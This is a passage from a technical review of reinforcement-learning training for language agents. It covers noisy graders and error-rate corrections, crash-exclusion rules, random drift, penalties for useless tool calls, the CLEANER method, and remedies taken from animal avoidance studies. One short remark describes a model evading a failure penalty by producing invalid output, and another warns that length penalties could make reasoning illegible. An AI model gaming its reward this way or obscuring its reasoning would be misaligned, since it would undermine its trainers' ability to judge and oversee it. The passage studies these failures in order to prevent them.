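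A second filter in *ClawGym II* shows how easily an exclusion rule can include the agent's own mistakes. Song and colleagues discard a rollout if its record splits into too many branches, which usually means the model has been repeating itself or producing invalid output. A model could escape the penalty for a failing attempt by producing more invalid output. Song and colleagues don't report whether such rollouts became more common. Responses that exceed the length limit raise the same problem. According to studies that Gupta and Joshi review, penalising these responses adds noise to the reward, while masking them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

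The opposite approach, penalizing crashes, has its own risk. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained a model on programming tasks with a reward of −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing patch and 0 for a patch that failed the tests. This removes any reason to crash, but it magnifies the effect of faults that the agent didn't cause. If the server crashes one of 16 rollouts and the other 15 submit wrong patches, GRPO gives the crashed rollout an advantage of −3.87 and each wrong patch +0.26, so the crash alone would determine the update on a task that no rollout solved.

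A team should record exclusions for each action and track how they change during training, whichever rule it chooses. If the exclusion rate rises while the infrastructure stays the same, the agent may be causing the crashes. The rules for training iCoder also call for a halt when too many rollouts go unjudged.

### Correcting for known error rates

Some faults leave no sign in an individual rollout, but a developer may still know how often they occur. Suppose a grader passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and fails a share $g$ of correct ones. Its Youden index is then $J = 1 - f - g$. The developer can replace each observed reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, with

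$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

On average, $\hat r$ equals the reward a perfect grader would have given. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction of this kind. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and corrects for them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model grader that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and failed 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50. The formula turns a pass into a reward of +1.32 and a fail into −0.67. On average, a correct answer then receives 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, or about 1, and a wrong answer receives about 0.

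If the same correction applies to every rollout in a group, it has no effect on GRPO's ordinary advantages. Subtracting the mean cancels $f$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $J$. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the correction multiplies both the learning signal and the random drift by $1/J$, much as a higher learning rate would.

The correction is more useful when error rates differ within a group. In the search-tool example, faults turn 15% of successes with the tool into failures and don't affect other rollouts. Dividing the reward for each success with the tool by 0.85 raises the tool's average from 68% back to 80%, and the trainer doesn't have to know which rollouts crashed. The correction would need a reliable fault rate for each tool. This result follows from the mathematics, and none of the work on noisy graders described here tests it on agents.

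A grader's error rates can also change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A correction based on one early measurement would therefore be wrong for many tasks, and would become less accurate as the model improved.

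No correction works when reward is fully noncontingent, because $J$ is then zero and the formula divides by zero. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend measuring $J$ early. They also found that wrongly passing bad answers often does more damage than wrongly failing good ones, even when $J$ is the same. At $J = 0.3$, their model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 under accurate grading. This supports a rule used by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, who pass a circuit design only if its test explicitly confirms success. They adopted the rule after some tests stopped early without reporting an error.

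### Limiting random drift

Larger batches reduce the drift in each update, but the balance between learning and drift depends on the total number of rollouts, as shown earlier. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare action. If the agent uses a tool in 1% of rollouts, 7.7% of groups of 8 contain at least one use, compared with 27.5% of groups of 32. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the AppWorld score from 79.5% to 63.1%. But the smaller groups also provided a quarter as many rollouts, so the result does not isolate the effect of group size.

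More rollouts also may not make up for a poor grader. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen models on school mathematics, with errors deliberately added to the grading. The errors lowered accuracy, and using many more rollouts per question did not close the gap, although theory predicted that enough training would.

A trainer can avoid the bias from clipping by using each batch for only one update. *Explore More, Drift Less* used this method and confirmed from its logs that clipping was never active. With two updates per batch, the score fell from 79.5% to 62.1%. The paper doesn't attribute the drop to clipping, because clipping affected less than 0.3% of tokens in that run, which also used smaller batches and twice as many updates.

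Another option is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model. Unlike most remedies, it acts on a ritual that has no effect on reward. In the two-action model, with a trainer that only subtracts the mean, the average change in the logit becomes

$$h\,p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta P - \beta(\theta - \theta_0)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model's logit and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An action with contingency $\Delta P$ settles at $\Delta P/\beta$ above its original logit. A useless action has $\Delta P = 0$, so it gradually returns to its original frequency, even in groups where every rollout succeeds.

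The return can be very slow. Suppose a ritual's probability began at 5% and has risen to 90%. With $h = 0.1$, it takes about 3,200 updates to fall to 50% if $\beta = 0.01$, and about 320,000 if $\beta = 0.0001$. *Explore More, Drift Less* used the stronger setting for programming and the weaker one for AppWorld, where training lasted only 90 updates. Removing the penalty lowered the AppWorld score to 72.5%, but the team didn't look for rituals. Rad and colleagues also point out that a KL penalty can't turn a misleading reward into a useful one.

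### Discouraging useless steps

A developer who knows which steps are useless can penalise them directly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, irrelevant cues made an agent search the web during mathematics problems, and the paper used a tool-necessity reward to correct this. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, received each question with the agent's chosen tool and input, and judged whether a competent model could answer without that tool. If so, the agent lost 0.5 points, half the value of a correct answer. The table gives the results on the simpler arithmetic problems with each cue present.

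| Cue | Searches, ordinary reward | Searches, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up source label | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Request for answer tags | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| The word "REFERENCE" | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 92.0% |

This is the best direct evidence that a useless habit in a language agent can be remedied. The remedy works well here because even a small model can correctly label a web search as unnecessary for arithmetic. Judging would be harder in programming, where an agent can often fix a bug without running the tests first. A strict judge might therefore label the tests unnecessary, even though they raise the chance of success.

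A mistaken judge could then teach the agent to avoid a useful tool. If a tool raises the chance of success by $\Delta P$ and the judge wrongly objects to a share $e$ of its uses, the penalty averages $0.5e$ per use. Using the tool lowers the agent's expected reward when $e$ exceeds $2\Delta P$. This threshold is 20% of uses for a tool that adds 10 percentage points, but only 4% for one that adds 2 points. A smaller penalty would raise the threshold.

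Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, change the rollout instead of the reward. When an agent's Python code fails, the agent gets up to three chances to correct it. If a correction works, the trainer removes the failed attempt and the error message, then trains on the edited rollout, in which the agent appears to succeed on its first try. The trainer keeps the agent's original reasoning if the new code closely resembles the old. Otherwise, it substitutes the reasoning from the correction. It then recalculates the probability of the corrected code given the edited history. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

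| Test | Ordinary training with tools | CLEANER |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 56.9% | 60.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6% | 26.8% |

CLEANER prevents training from reinforcing the mistakes in a successful rollout. It might also help with temporary faults, such as a server rejecting a tool call and then accepting the same call, because the trainer would remove the rejection and reinforce the call. But a model trained only on edited rollouts would never practise recovering from errors, and could learn to give up at the first one. Xu and colleagues therefore left 30% of rollouts unedited for their 7-billion-parameter model. CLEANER would also miss a ritual such as listing a directory twice, because the extra command doesn't cause an error.

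Length penalties don't require a judge, but besides the drawbacks described earlier, they could push a model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it. Google's experiment with pressure on written reasoning is a reason for caution, although that pressure targeted shortcuts rather than length. A safer design would penalize only extra tool calls in successful rollouts, not long reasoning. No study described here tests whether that design reduces rituals.

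A hard limit on length is a cruder alternative. In iCoder's training, average reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to 0.02 for those near the limit, and the longest ones repeated fragments of reasoning or code. The team therefore capped the combined length of prompt and response. Training also reduced some repetition. On one task, the earlier model restated the same dead end 971 times without writing a program. The trained model found a way around it in a response 63% shorter.

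### Remedies from animal experiments

These remedies mostly address extra steps. An agent that avoids a useful action has a different problem, because it no longer collects the evidence it needs. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals that kept avoiding shocks after they had stopped.

In response prevention, the experimenter blocks the avoidance response so that the animal can discover that the danger has gone. In the 1960s, the psychologist Morrie Baum trained rats to avoid shocks by jumping onto a ledge. He then turned off the shocks and withdrew the ledge. When he returned it, these rats stopped jumping sooner than rats that had been free to jump throughout. The method doesn't always work. When Solomon, Kamin and Wynne blocked their dogs' jumps with a glass barrier, most of the dogs resumed jumping once they could.

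The trainer can also require the avoided tool in some rollouts during training. Suppose the agent uses a repaired tool in 1% of rollouts, and the trainer requires it in a random half. The tool then appears in about half of the rollouts. If the trainer treats the required uses as the agent's own choices, the average change in the logit is $h\,b(1-b)\,\Delta P$, where $b$ is the share of rollouts with the tool. This is about 25 times the average change without the requirement. With $h = 0.1$ and $\Delta P = 0.10$, the probability that the agent chooses the tool would return to 50% in about 1,900 updates instead of 10,800. The average change still has the same sign as $\Delta P$, so a useless tool would gain nothing on average.

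A statistically exact method would weight each tool use by how likely the agent was to choose it, which would remove the bias but also cancel the gain in average speed. No published experiment appears to have tested required tool use as a treatment for an avoidance habit. If the requirement is in the prompt, the agent might use the tool only when told to, much as extinguished behaviour can return in a new context. The trainer should therefore phase out the instruction and test the agent without it.

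Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) treated dogs that had stopped trying to escape after uncontrollable shocks. They pulled each dog across the box on a leash during the shock, so that it experienced the shock ending when it crossed. The dogs needed a lot of pulling at first, then less, and eventually crossed on their own. The study was small, but these dogs had repeatedly failed to escape before the treatment.

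For a language agent, the counterpart would be demonstrations in which another agent meets an error, tries again and succeeds. Lv and colleagues changed how a model reacts to tool failures by fine-tuning it on examples, although their examples taught it to stop when a task was impossible. Examples of both temporary and permanent faults could teach a model to distinguish the two. No study appears to have tested such demonstrations on an agent that learned to give up because of faulty training.

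One stage of iCoder's training is similar in some ways. The team selected 1,874 tasks that the model failed at first but solved after feedback from the grader. A frozen copy of the model received a plan, the failed attempts and the feedback, then scored text that the model in training had written without this help. Training only on the copy's scores made the model worse on every test that had an earlier score for comparison. When test results determined whether to reinforce an attempt, and the copy's scores only helped to divide the credit among the attempt's words, the score on one set of circuit designs rose from 22.5% to 36.6%. This suggests that demonstrations should end in success that a grader has confirmed.

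Immunisation gives an animal control over an outcome before exposing it to a period without control. In their 1967 study, Seligman and Maier first let some dogs learn to escape shocks by jumping a barrier in a box. These dogs then received inescapable shocks in a harness, but still escaped when they were returned to the box. They had already practised the jump that the test required, which could account for part of the benefit.

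The counterpart is early training on solvable tasks in a reliable environment. iCoder's trainer began mainly with tasks that the model solved more than half the time and added harder ones as it improved, but the team didn't compare this with another order. Such training may protect good habits from random drift, because with one rollout per update, a typical random step in the logit is five times smaller for a habit that the model follows 99% of the time than for one it follows 50% of the time. However, the smaller steps would also protect bad habits, and early training on solvable tasks is also untested as a defence against uncontrollable failure.

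### When a team finds a fault mid-run

A team that finds an environment fault during training has to decide whether to continue from the current weights or return to an earlier checkpoint. The sequence of steps below is based on the evidence above, but no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Stop updating the model.** Save the current weights, the logs and the last checkpoint from before the fault. Leave the learning algorithm alone for now, since the KwaiKAT Team spent considerable effort adjusting its algorithm before it found the sandbox failures.
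2. **Find out when the fault began and which rollouts it affected.** Regrade stored outputs, replay a sample of crashes and count faults separately for each action.
3. **Repair the environment and check it.** The grader should pass known solutions and reject empty ones, and replays should give consistent results.
4. **Work out what the faulty reward could have taught.** Under GRPO, groups in which every rollout failed leave nothing to undo, and faults that struck at random mainly added drift. A fault that affected one action needs the most attention, because it may have pushed the policy steadily in the wrong direction. Under PPO, the second network may also have learned to expect the wrong rewards.
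5. **Compare the old and current checkpoints in the repaired environment.** Measure how often each one uses the affected actions as well as how often it succeeds. Require any action that the current model now avoids in a random half of the test rollouts, to see whether it still helps.
6. **Choose a checkpoint.** In the two-action model, if the fault lasted for $k$ updates, ordinary training needs about $k \times c_f/c_s$ updates to reverse its effect on a habit. Here $c_f$ is the size of the misleading contingency during the fault and $c_s$ is the size of the correct one after the repair. Returning to the old checkpoint means repeating $k$ updates, so it is quicker when $c_f$ is larger than $c_s$. After the full outage in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.70/0.10, and continuing would take seven times as long as going back. After the 15% fault, it is 0.02/0.10, so the team should continue.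 For a harmless ritual, $c_s$ is zero and ordinary training never reverses the habit on average. The team can then go back, add a penalty or decide that the ritual doesn't matter.
7. **Resume with safeguards.** Exclude confirmed faults, log the exclusion rate for each action, and discard any training examples that the faulty run produced. Then check for the old habit in several environments, including some that the model hasn't seen.

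The rule in step 6 applies to one habit at a time, and going back also discards everything useful the model has learned since. *CLEANER* offers limited evidence that late repairs can work less well than early ones. When Xu and colleagues introduced their method at step 200 of an ordinary run, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the 2024 mathematics test and 1.0 on the 2025 test, but the model didn't match one that had used the method from the start. If a team has the resources, it would learn the most by briefly continuing from both checkpoints and comparing the results.
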